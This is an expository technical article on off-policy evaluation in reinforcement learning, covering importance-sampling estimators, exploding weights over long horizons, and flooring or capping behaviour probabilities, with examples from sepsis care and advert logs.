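# Exploding importance weights in off-policy evaluation, and the practice of clipping behaviour probabilities

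## Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions that a different rule made. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A large class of methods, called importance sampling, weights each record by the ratio of its probability under the new rule to its probability under the old one. Computing this ratio requires dividing by the old rule's probability of the logged action, so the weight can become huge when that probability is small. Practitioners therefore commonly replace very small probabilities with a floor such as 0.01.

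### Why judge a policy before running it

Such an estimate would be useful in treating sepsis, an infection that damages the patient's organs. Patients with sepsis in intensive care receive intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It is hard to tell which doses are right, because a patient may die or recover days after the decisions that led to that outcome. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the records of 19,275 such patients. They divided each stay into four-hour intervals and grouped the doses of each treatment into five levels, giving 25 possible choices per interval. They ran a standard learning algorithm on these records to find the choices that would keep the most patients alive.

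For the sickest patients, the resulting rules tended to recommend hardly any treatment. This makes little clinical sense, but it follows from the data. Most very sick patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The records included no comparable patients who went untreated, so they held no evidence against withholding treatment. A hospital that tested the recommendation by following it would risk harming patients.

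The same problem arises on websites, where the stakes are lower. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) lists choosing adverts for visitors, choosing lessons for students and choosing medical treatments as cases where deploying a bad rule is costly or dangerous. In each case, a rule is already in use and there is a log of its decisions.

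### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each state, where the state is whatever the decision-maker knows at that moment. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action and 0 on all the others. A *trajectory* is one logged sequence of states, actions and rewards, T steps long; in the sepsis data it is one patient's stay. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

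G = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy is the average return it would earn over very many trajectories. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, assign a reward of 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, and evaluate with γ = 1, so a value of 85 means that 85% of patients would survive under the policy.

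The *behaviour policy*, b, is the policy that chose the actions in the log. In a hospital, it is the combined habits of the clinicians. The *evaluation policy*, π, is the policy whose value we want to estimate without running it. Averaging the logged returns would estimate the value of b rather than π.

### Why weighting by a ratio gives the right answer

Suppose first that there is only one step. Clinicians give treatment A to 80% of patients and treatment B to 20%, while the evaluation policy would give each to half. Among 100 patients, the log holds about 80 A's and 20 B's. If we count each A patient as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a patient and each B patient as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 patients, the weighted totals are about 50 and 50, the mix the evaluation policy would have produced.

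These multipliers are *step ratios*. The step ratio ρ is the evaluation policy's probability of the logged action divided by the behaviour policy's, π(a|s)/b(a|s). Write R(s,a) for the mean reward of action a in state s. The average of the weighted reward, over actions that the behaviour policy draws, is

Average of ρ × r under b = Σₐ b(a|s) × (π(a|s) / b(a|s)) × R(s,a)

= Σₐ π(a|s) × R(s,a), the average reward under π.

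The behaviour probability cancels, leaving the quantity we want to estimate. The estimator is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that its errors average to zero over many repetitions of the data collection. Any single estimate may still be far off, because unbiasedness puts no limit on the estimator's *variance*, which measures how widely its estimates scatter from one dataset to the next.

The cancellation requires b(a|s) to be above zero wherever π(a|s) is; otherwise the sum silently loses a term. This condition is called *overlap*, and in practice the behaviour probabilities should also not be tiny. No estimator can make up for a lack of overlap. As Agarwal and Kakade (2019) point out in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, when two policies systematically disagree on some fraction of cases, an error proportional to that fraction is in general unavoidable, because the log contains no data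 on what would have happened under the other choice.

Now take T steps. The probability of a whole trajectory under the behaviour policy is a product in which the policy's choices alternate with the responses of the world:

p(s₁) × b(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × b(a₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

Under the evaluation policy the product is the same except that π stands in place of b. Dividing one by the other removes every factor p, since the patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. What is left is the *trajectory weight*, the product of the step ratios:

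w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

The one-step argument then applies to whole trajectories instead of single actions, so w × G is an unbiased estimate of the evaluation policy's value. The method is attractive because computing w requires only the two policies' probabilities, not a model of how sepsis develops.

Importance weights are enough only if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the clinicians' choice and the outcome. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and die more often. If the state leaves out how sick the patient was, treatment will look harmful, and the weights will not correct this because their probabilities are conditioned on the incomplete state. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test on the data can confirm that nothing is missing, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether the state is complete.

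### The estimators

The log contains n trajectories. Trajectory i has weight wᵢ, return Gᵢ and reward rᵢₜ at step t, and wᵢₜ is the product of its step ratios over the first t steps.

*Ordinary importance sampling* (IS) averages the weighted returns:

IS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ

The ordinary importance sampling estimator is unbiased under overlap, but it can return impossible values, such as a survival rate above 100%, because the weights in a sample need not add up to the sample size n.

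*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) is the self-normalised form, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

WIS = Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The WIS estimate is a weighted average of the logged returns, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. However, it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate equals that trajectory's return, which estimates the behaviour policy's value rather than the evaluation policy's. The bias shrinks as trajectories accumulate, because the average weight tends to 1. The estimator is *consistent*, meaning that it converges on the right value with enough data.

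*Per-decision importance sampling* (PDIS) weights each reward only by the step ratios up to the moment when it arrived:

PDIS = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ wᵢₜ rᵢₜ

A reward on day one cannot depend on a dose given on day three, so weighting that reward by the day-three ratio only adds noise. Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) leaves that ratio out, which keeps the estimator unbiased and often lowers the variance. When the only reward comes at the end, as with survival in the sepsis data, PDIS has no ratios to leave out and gives the same estimate as ordinary importance sampling (IS).

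*Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling* (CPDIS) applies self-normalisation separately at each step:

CPDIS = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (Σᵢ wᵢₜ rᵢₜ / Σᵢ wᵢₜ)

Like WIS, it is biased but consistent. Jiang and Li (2015) call it step-wise WIS in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and report that researchers consider it the most practical of these four estimators for producing a single best estimate.

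There is a quite different way to go about the problem, which is to fit a model that predicts returns and read the policy's value off the model. That involves no weights and usually has low variance, but if the model is wrong the estimate is wrong too, by an amount that is hard to determine from the data. The *doubly robust* estimator (DR) combines the two approaches. Let Q̂(s,a) be the model's prediction of the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and let V̂(s) be the average of Q̂(s,a) over the actions π would take. At each step the model's error is

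δᵢₜ = rᵢₜ + γ V̂(next state) − Q̂(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ)

with V̂ equal to zero once the trajectory has ended. The estimator starts from the model's prediction for the initial states and adds the weighted errors as a correction:

DR = (1/n) Σᵢ ( V̂(sᵢ₁) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ wᵢₜ δᵢₜ )

The doubly robust (DR) estimator corrects the model's predictions using their errors, multiplied by the importance weights. Large weights therefore have little effect when the model is good, because the errors are small. The correction also removes a poor model's bias, provided that the behaviour probabilities are right and the model was fitted on separate data. If the model predicts zero everywhere, DR reduces to per-decision importance sampling (PDIS). The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only an accurate model or correct behaviour probabilities, not both.

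Thomas and Brunskill introduced the *weighted doubly robust* estimator (WDR), which normalises the weights in the correction at each step:

WDR = (1/n) Σᵢ V̂(sᵢ₁) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (Σᵢ wᵢₜ δᵢₜ / Σᵢ wᵢₜ)

Practitioners accept this bias deliberately. Estimators are usually judged by their mean squared error, which equals variance plus the square of bias, so a little bias is worthwhile if it greatly reduces variance. WIS and CPDIS rely on the same trade-off.

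### How much data is left after weighting

Weights of very different sizes mean that a few trajectories decide the estimate. The *effective sample size* puts a number on this:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted data. Four trajectories with weight 1 each give 4. If one of the four has weight 10 instead, the formula gives 169/103, or about 1.6, so the estimate rests on little more than one patient's data.

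The effective sample size can stay fairly large when the two policies are close, but it can also collapse. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* reports effective sample sizes of 705 to 785 for three learned policies for treating low blood pressure, against 1,000 for current practice. Gottesman and colleagues use the same term for a cruder count, the number of patients with nonzero weight. In their test set of 3,855 patients, that number averaged 25 for the learned sepsis policy. The policy was deterministic, so a patient got zero weight if even one dose differed from its recommendation. The patients who remained had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals against 13 in the data as a whole, because a short stay gives fewer chances to depart from the policy.

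A common response is to soften the evaluation policy by giving a small probability to the actions it does not recommend. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mention 0.01 as a typical total for these actions. This 0.01 enters the numerator of the step ratio and is separate from any floor on the behaviour probability, which is in the denominator. The estimate is then strictly for the softened policy, which is usually close to the original.

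### Recorded and fitted probabilities

Every formula above except the pure model prediction needs b(a|s) for the logged actions. The log sometimes contains this probability, as when a website draws its adverts at random from a known distribution and stores the probability next to each advert. Thomas and Brunskill assume throughout that the behaviour policies are known.

A patient's chart records the dose clinicians gave but not the probability that they would have given another, so the analyst has to estimate the behaviour policy from the data. When there are few distinct states, counting is enough. If a state occurs 100 times and clinicians chose an action in two of those cases, the action's estimated probability is 0.02. With continuous measurements such as blood pressure, the analyst trains a classifier to predict the action from the state and uses its predicted probabilities. Sun and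 Tang used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar recorded states and calculates the share in which clinicians chose the action. They had also fitted a neural network, but left it out of their evaluation results because it led to low effective sample sizes. The patients were the same in both cases, so the choice of classifier alone can change the effective sample size.

The proof that ordinary importance sampling is unbiased relies on dividing by the true b(a|s). *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) notes that the estimator may no longer be unbiased when a fitted estimate replaces the true probability.

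### A running example

A simulation of tumour growth in cancer patients, used in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the sizes of these weights. At each of 30 steps, the choice is whether to give chemotherapy. The evaluation policy is deterministic. The behaviour policy follows it 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two actions at random. The log holds 500 trajectories.

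A random pick is the recommended action half the time, so the behaviour policy takes that action with probability 0.95 + 0.05/2 = 0.975 and the other one with probability 0.025. The ratio at a step is 1/0.975, about 1.026, if the behaviour policy took the recommended action, and 0 if it took the other, which the evaluation policy never takes. A trajectory with the recommended action at all 30 steps has weight (1/0.975)³⁰, about 2.1, and every other trajectory has weight 0.

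The chance of agreeing 30 times in a row is 0.975³⁰, or about 0.47, so about 234 of the 500 trajectories should have nonzero weight. Their weights are all equal, so the effective sample size is also 234. WIS is the average return of these trajectories. IS also depends on how many there are: if 250 trajectories agree throughout instead of 234, IS is about 7% above their average return, while WIS still equals it. PDIS uses more of the log, since a trajectory that first differs at step 20 still contributes its rewards from the first 19 steps.

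All this assumes that the weights are calculated from the behaviour policy's true probabilities. With those, no trajectory in this example can have an importance weight above about 2.1. Lobo and colleagues could have used the true probabilities, since they wrote the behaviour policy themselves, but they estimated them by logistic regression, as an analyst with hospital records would have to do.

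## How small probabilities make the weights explode

In the tumour simulation, no weight can exceed about 2.1, because the behaviour policy nearly always takes the required action and a trajectory has only 30 steps. If either condition fails, the weights can become huge. A single step ratio can be enormous if the evaluation policy requires an action that is very rare in the log. Many ordinary step ratios can also multiply into an enormous number if the trajectories are long enough. The usual response is to set a floor on the behaviour probability, but this acts on one step at a time, so its effect depends on which cause made the weights large.

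### One rare action

Take a single decision and a deterministic evaluation policy, and let p be the behaviour policy's probability of the required action. The weight is 1/p if the log shows that action, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p × 1/p = 1 for every p. Its mean square, which statisticians call the *second moment*, is

Mean of w² = p × (1/p)² = 1/p

The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean, so here it is 1/p − 1. If the action becomes ten times rarer, the mean stays at 1 and the variance becomes about ten times larger.

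Suppose p = 0.001 and the log has 1,000 records. The chance that no record contains the required action is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that exactly one record does, with weight 1,000, is also about 37%, and the chance that two or more do is about 26%.

Suppose the required action is a treatment that 80% of patients survive. In 45% of datasets, no patient received it and survived, so ordinary importance sampling (IS) estimates survival at 0%. In 36% of datasets, exactly one patient did, and the estimate is 100%. In the other 19%, the estimate is 200% or more. No dataset of this size can give 80%, although the estimates average exactly 80% over many datasets.

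The standard error of this estimate is about 89 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 320,000 records, whereas 64 patients treated under the policy would give the same precision. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) would need about 64,000 records, because dividing by the sum of the weights removes the error caused by chance variation in how many patients received the treatment. If no patients received it, WIS is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

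If the evaluation policy also chooses at random, the second moment of the step ratio in a state s is

m(s) = Σₐ π(a|s)² / b(a|s)

A tiny behaviour probability makes the importance weight large only when the evaluation policy's probability is much larger. If both policies take an action once in a thousand cases, the weight is 1. If the evaluation policy instead takes it half the time, that action alone adds 0.5²/0.001 = 250 to the weight's second moment.

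The Open Bandit Dataset, a public log of items displayed to website visitors and their clicks, gives a practical example of how large the weights can get. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues, 2026) used this dataset. The behaviour policy was Thompson sampling, which shows each item with roughly the probability that it is the best one, given the clicks so far. The evaluation policy picked uniformly among 80 items. Each of the 12,357,200 logged displays therefore had weight (1/80)/b, where b is the recorded probability of showing that item.

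The largest weight was 12,500, which corresponds to a behaviour probability of one in a million. The effective sample size was 0.16% of the log, or about 20,000 displays out of more than 12 million. The dataset also contains a separate log of 1,374,327 displays that a uniformly random policy actually chose. Although the reweighted log is much larger, its effective sample size was about a seventieth of the number of displays in this separate log.

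The weights were large because Thompson sampling had almost stopped showing items that seemed unpopular, while the uniform policy would show them as often as any other. Each record involved only one decision, and the website had recorded the probabilities, so errors in estimating them did not contribute. Suvorikova and colleagues left these weights unchanged. They were studying a different kind of clipping, applied to the updates of a click-prediction model during training.

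### Many ordinary steps

Over T steps, the same deterministic policy needs the behaviour policy to agree with it T times. If the probability of agreement is p at every step, a trajectory agrees throughout with probability pᵀ and then has weight 1/pᵀ. All other trajectories have weight 0. The second moment is

Mean of w² = pᵀ × (1/pᵀ)² = 1/pᵀ

With p = 0.5 and 20 steps, on average one trajectory in 1,048,576 agrees with the target policy at every step, and its weight is 1,048,576. The weight is this large even though no behaviour probability is small and no step ratio exceeds 2. About nine in ten logs of 100,000 such trajectories would contain none that agrees at every step.

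| Probability of agreement per step | Steps | Trajectories that agree throughout | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.975 | 30 | 47% | 2.1 |
| 0.975 | 300 | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 in 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |

The second row shows the tumour simulation, where the weights are harmless. With ten times as many steps, they would grow to about 2,000, and most logs of 500 trajectories would contain no trajectory that agrees with the target policy at every step.

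For evaluation policies that choose at random the calculation goes one step at a time. Given everything that has happened before step T, the mean of ρ_T² is m(s_T). If m has the same value in every state, the last step multiplies the second moment of the weight by m, the step before it does the same, and so on back to the first:

Mean of w² = m × m × … × m = mᵀ

The mean of a step ratio is 1, so m is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the two policies are identical. Any fixed disagreement between them therefore makes the second moment grow exponentially with the number of steps. When m differs between states, the second moment has no such simple formula, but it grows similarly as long as trajectories keep passing through states where the policies disagree.

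The same multiplication occurs when developers train a language model on text that a slightly different version of it produced. Each word or piece of a word is one step. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) points out that small shifts in the probability of each piece can give the weights of whole sequences a heavy tail, so that a few sequences dominate an update. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 gives a weight of about 0.00004.

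*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports that multiplying the ratios led to vanishing estimates or explosive variance on simulated robot-control tasks that last up to 1,000 steps. This happened even though the behaviour policy was close to the evaluation policy, with 90% of the logged actions coming from the evaluation policy and only 10% from random sampling.

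### What happens to intensive-care records

The sepsis data combine long trajectories with a wide choice of actions, so the learned policy left only about 25 test patients with a nonzero weight. Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem with the deterministic policy closest to current practice, which always gives the dose that clinicians most often chose in that state. Only 167 patients, about 4%, kept a nonzero weight, because clinicians vary their doses enough that hardly anyone receives the most common one every time. These patients' stays were again short, averaging 6 intervals.

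With so few patients left, the estimators that do not normalise the weights gave answers many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The normalised estimators stayed within this range but could still be misleading. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling (WPDIS), for example, a policy of never treating anyone appeared better than all the others. The only patients who matched that policy to the end had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

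These results date from 2018, and the same difficulty arises in recent work on the same kind of records. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) wanted to test whether weighting makes patients comparable when they received different sequences of doses. Each stay had up to 18 steps, with 25 dose combinations at each. The test weights each patient by one over the product of the behaviour probabilities, which is the trajectory weight for a policy that prescribes exactly that patient's sequence. It then compares the weighted averages of the patients' characteristics between two sequences.

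The ratio between the variances of the two groups diverged by the fourth step. With 25 choices at each step, four steps allow 390,625 sequences, so almost every sequence is rare. When Spear and colleagues kept only the five levels of fluids and ignored vasopressors, the ratio diverged at the fifth step, a small gain for giving up four fifths of the choices. They conclude that either existing studies of this kind are biased, or the test is too noisy over long horizons to check them. Either way, the studies lack the statistical support they need.

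### Why most estimates miss on the same side

Importance-weighted estimates with a large variance are usually spread unevenly around the true value. If returns are positive, most datasets give an estimate that is too low and a few give one that is far too high.

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the evaluation policy takes the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The step ratios are then 1.6 and 0.4. A typical trajectory of 20 steps contains each action about ten times, so its weight is about (1.6 × 0.4)¹⁰, or 0.012. The mean weight is 1, as always, but about 94% of trajectories have a weight below 1.

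Trajectories that take the first action at least 16 times, as the evaluation policy typically would, make up on average 0.6% of the log but carry 63% of the expected total weight. More than half of all logs of 100 trajectories contain none of them. If every return is 1, so that the true value is also 1, the IS estimates from those logs average only 0.37.

The problem gets worse as trajectories get longer. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that as T grows, the weight of a trajectory shrinks to zero with probability 1, roughly as e^(−cT). Here c is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the behaviour policy from the evaluation policy, a measure of how much they differ, averaged over the states that the behaviour policy visits. The proof assumes that these visits follow a stable long-run pattern.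 In the two-action example e^(−c) is 0.8, so a typical weight after T steps is about 0.8ᵀ. The mean remains 1, but the second moment grows as 1.36ᵀ, since m = 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36.

The logarithm of the weight is a sum of T terms, one for each step, and sums of many terms tend towards a bell curve. The weight is therefore approximately log-normal, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, with a long tail to the right. The approximation is better for typical weights than for rare ones, so it is risky to calculate the variance from it.

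We also can't reliably estimate the variance from the log. After 50 steps, the second moment in the two-action example is about 4.8 million. Two thirds of that comes from trajectories that take the first action at least 47 times, which the behaviour policy produces about once in 54 billion attempts. No realistic log contains one, so the sample variance will look far smaller than the true variance, and a confidence interval calculated from it will be far too narrow. The weights should average 1, so an average well below 1 is a warning that the trajectories with very large weights are probably missing.

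The direction of the error depends on the sign of the returns. An IS estimate shifts towards zero when high-weight trajectories are missing from the dataset, so a policy whose returns are all negative will usually look better than it is. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change which of two policies has the higher estimate in a typical dataset, even though it cannot change which one is better when all trajectories have the same length. WIS estimates do not shift towards zero in this way, but they depend on the same few trajectories.

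In *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, Kouw and Loog (2018) found a similar skew, but in the opposite direction, when using weights to estimate a prediction model's error on a different population. With small samples, most of their estimates were too high and a few were much too low. This skew led to poor choices of the model's settings. An analyst who uses weighted estimates to choose between policies risks the same kind of mistake.

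A large second moment shows that the average squared error is large, but not how often a really bad estimate occurs. Chebyshev's inequality gives a guarantee. If no return exceeds G_max in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error ≤ G_max × √( mean of w² / (δ n) )

For the rare treatment with p = 0.001 and 1,000 records, δ = 0.05 gives a margin of about 4.5 times G_max, which is too wide to be useful for a survival rate. But Chebyshev's inequality is crude. For averages of well-behaved data, the factor 1/√δ can be replaced by roughly √log(1/δ), which grows much more slowly as δ shrinks. One could hope for the same improvement here.

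Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, show that ordinary importance sampling offers no such improvement in general. Their *anticoncentration* bound is a lower limit on the error. For some pair of distributions and some bounded return, if n is large enough, then with probability at least δ

error ≥ G_max × √( (mean of w² − 1) / (δ n) )

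up to a factor close to 1 when δ is small. This matches Chebyshev's guarantee almost exactly. An analyst who wants to reduce the risk of a wrong interval from one in 20 to one in 2,000 must make the interval ten times wider. With well-behaved data, about one and a half times would do.

The result rules out a general guarantee for unmodified weights that is much better than Chebyshev's. It proves that worst-case distributions exist, but a given hospital log may behave better. It also applies only to the ordinary estimator, so estimators that change the weights may have better guarantees.

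### Must the variance grow exponentially with the horizon?

The number of steps is also called the horizon. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave the problem its usual name, the "curse of horizon", by analogy with the "curse of dimensionality" in dynamic programming. The usual argument, given above, is that the weight is a product of T ratios, so its second moment grows like mᵀ. In *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Yin and Wang (2020) state the common conclusion that the variance of standard importance sampling methods scales exponentially with the horizon.

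This holds for the ordinary estimator under fairly general conditions. Liu and colleagues prove that, for long enough horizons, its variance is at least exponential in T. They assume the stable long-run behaviour mentioned above, bounded step ratios, and two policies that differ. Earlier arguments treated the steps as independent draws, but theirs allows each state to depend on the one before, as a patient's condition does.

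Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) is a less clear case, because it weights an early reward only by the few ratios that precede it. Let U be the largest step ratio that can occur, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The weight at step t is at most Uᵗ, and discounting multiplies the reward by γᵗ⁻¹. The term for step t is therefore at most

Uᵗ × γᵗ⁻¹ = U × (Uγ)ᵗ⁻¹

If Uγ ≤ 1, no term exceeds U. The sum of T terms is then at most TU and its variance at most T²U², so the variance grows at most quadratically with the horizon rather than exponentially. Liu and colleagues give this condition and a second one, under which expected rewards shrink fast enough over time to offset the growing weights.

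How much this helps depends on the discount factor. In the tumour simulation, U is 1/0.975, so γ must be at most 0.975, which is a plausible value. If the behaviour policy takes the required action half the time, γ must be at most 0.5, and a reward ten steps later then counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. PDIS avoids exponential growth in that case because distant rewards hardly count. With no discounting, the condition requires U = 1, so the policies must be identical.

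The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the variance may still be moderate when Uγ is somewhat above 1. But if γ is close enough to 1 and the expected reward does not fade exponentially fast, the variance of PDIS also grows at least exponentially. A task with a steady positive reward and little discounting meets both requirements. In the sepsis evaluations, PDIS coincides with ordinary importance sampling, so its variance grows exponentially there too.

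PDIS can even have a higher variance than the ordinary estimator. Liu and colleagues constructed two-step problems in which they could calculate the variances exactly, and in one of them the ordinary estimator had variance 0.12 and PDIS 0.2448. A simpler example shows how. Suppose the first step always gives a reward of 1 and involves no choice. At the second step, the behaviour policy picks either of two actions, A and B, with equal probability, while the evaluation policy takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A gives a reward of 0 and B gives a reward of 1, so the true value is 1.4.

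The ratios are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Ordinary importance sampling gives 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 after A and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 after B. PDIS leaves the first reward unweighted and gives 1 after A and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 after B. Both average 1.4, but PDIS has four times the variance, 0.16 against 0.04. The second ratio is low when the return is high, so weighting the whole return brings the two estimates closer together than weighting only the second reward. Liu and colleagues show that PDIS cannot have the larger variance if large weights go together with large weighted rewards. They expect this condition to be common when the evaluation policy is close to the best one, since it then favours trajectories with high rewards.

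The discussion so far covers particular estimators, and a better one might avoid the problem. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, looked for the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve with a large amount of data. This error depends on whether the process is *Markov*, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

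Without the Markov assumption, the smallest achievable mean squared error generally grows exponentially with the horizon if the policies stay different and the outcomes stay uncertain. Knowing the behaviour policy exactly does not reduce this minimum. With the Markov assumption, it can grow as slowly as the square of the horizon, because an estimator can use ratios of how often each policy visits a state instead of multiplying probability ratios across every step. This slower growth also requires the visit ratios to stay bounded.

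Kallus and Uehara (2019) study very long and infinite horizons in a second paper, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*. If the process changes over time, evaluation is feasible only when the two policies are sufficiently similar. If the process is Markov and its rules stay the same, even a single long trajectory can be enough to evaluate a quite different policy.

So some estimators avoid the exponential growth, but they need the stronger assumption that the state is Markov. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that this assumption helps only where it is scientifically credible. In intensive care, whether it is credible is a medical question. If a patient's response to a vasopressor depends on the doses of the previous two days, a state that records only the current blood pressure is not Markov. The analyst can fix this by including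 the whole history in the state, but then, as Kallus and Uehara observe, the ratio of state frequencies becomes the product of all the step ratios again.

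## What a floor on the behaviour probability does

A floor on the behaviour probability is a much simpler response to exploding weights than estimating how often each policy visits a state. If the floor is c, the step ratio becomes

floored step ratio = π(a|s) / max(b(a|s), c)

With a floor of c = 0.01, an action that clinicians chose once in a thousand cases counts as if they had chosen it once in a hundred. If the evaluation policy always chooses that action, its weight drops from 1,000 to 100. Probabilities above the floor stay unchanged. For a single decision, a short calculation gives the exact bias and variance, but products of many floored ratios behave quite differently.

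### A rule for estimated probabilities

*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) used this rule to evaluate ways of choosing adverts, and noted that the rule resembled an earlier method of bounding the terms of an importance-sampling average. The data came from an online advertising company's log, which showed which advert appeared on which web page and whether the visitor clicked. The log did not include the probability of choosing each advert, and the company's system may not have chosen at random at all.

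Strehl and colleagues avoided this problem by considering the whole period of the log. Suppose a system always shows advert A on a page on Monday and advert B on Tuesday. If both days bring the same number of visits and the same kind of visitors, the log looks like one from a policy that shows each advert half the time. The behaviour probability b(a|x) is then the frequency with which advert a appeared on page x, which the analyst can estimate as b̂.

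Their method turns each logged event into a tuple of four items:

(x, a, r, 1/max(b̂(a|x), c))

Each event has a page, an advert, a reward (1 for a click and 0 otherwise) and an importance weight. To evaluate a deterministic policy, one sums reward times weight over the events where the policy would have shown the same advert, then divides by the total number of events.

A floor is especially useful when the behaviour probabilities are estimated, because a small error in a small probability produces a large error in the weight. Suppose the true probability is 0.011 and the estimate is 0.001. The weight is then 1,000 instead of 91, so on average the action counts 11 times as much as it should. With a floor of 0.01, the weight is 100 and the action counts only 10% more than it should.

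Strehl and colleagues turned this into a bound. Take the largest error in b̂ over the actions in each context, square it, and average over contexts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the behaviour policy takes the required action with a true probability of at least c in every context, then

|average estimate − true value| ≤ √(mean squared error of b̂) / c

A typical error of 0.005 in the probabilities gives a bound of 0.5 when c = 0.01 and 0.1 when c = 0.05, so a lower floor requires more accurate probabilities. A better analysis could not remove the division by c, because the error can be exactly ε/c. This happens when every reward is 1, the true probability is c + ε and the estimated probability is c, which makes the average value estimate (c + ε)/c. Large errors in the probabilities can still do great harm. With c = 0.01, an action whose true probability is 0.5 and whose estimated probability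 is 0.01 or less gets 50 times the weight it should.

The bound changes when the true probability is below c. The denominator is then larger than the true probability, because it is at least c whatever the value of b̂. The average estimate for that context can therefore only be too low, and it may leave out nearly all of the reward. Strehl and colleagues describe this as "underestimate, but don't overestimate". They consider it critical when an algorithm searches many policies for the one with the highest estimate, since the search could otherwise select a policy whose actions hardly appear in the log. The guarantee does not cover contexts with true probabilities above c, where errors in b̂ can raise or lower the estimate.

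The experiment used 35 million training events and 19 million later test events, covering about 3.4 million pages and 880,000 adverts. The estimate b̂ came from counting how often each advert appeared on each page. An advert that appeared at least once on a page with 50 visits therefore has an estimated probability of at least 0.02. By the same arithmetic, a floor of 0.01 can change weights only on pages with more than 100 visits, and a floor of 0.05 only on pages with more than 20.

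The choice of floor still had a large effect on the estimates. One of the policies they evaluated picked at random among the adverts that had appeared on the page. Raising the floor c from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered this policy's estimated click rate on the same test events from 1.54% to 1.11%, a drop of more than a quarter. The best learned policy had an estimated click rate of 1.93%, while the company's own system had an actual rate of 2.13%. Strehl and colleagues warn against comparing these two numbers, partly because the floor makes the estimate too low and partly because the policy had to choose among adverts from the whole period, including some no longer on offer. The results were enough to rank learned policies above random ones, but not to determine whether the best learned policy would beat the existing system.

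### Floors, caps and trimming

Researchers use the word "clipping" for at least three operations. A floor raises the denominator of the ratio to at least c. A cap limits the ratio itself to at most M, so the weight is min(π/b, M). Trimming drops a record if its behaviour probability is too small, in effect giving it weight 0. The table shows the results of applying each operation to the same five records, with c = 0.01 for the floor and for trimming, and M = 100 for the cap.

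| π | b | Original ratio | Floor | Cap | Trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

For a deterministic evaluation policy, the floor and the cap are the same operation if M = 1/c. The numerator is 1 whenever the weight is not zero, and

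min(1/b, M) = 1/max(b, 1/M)

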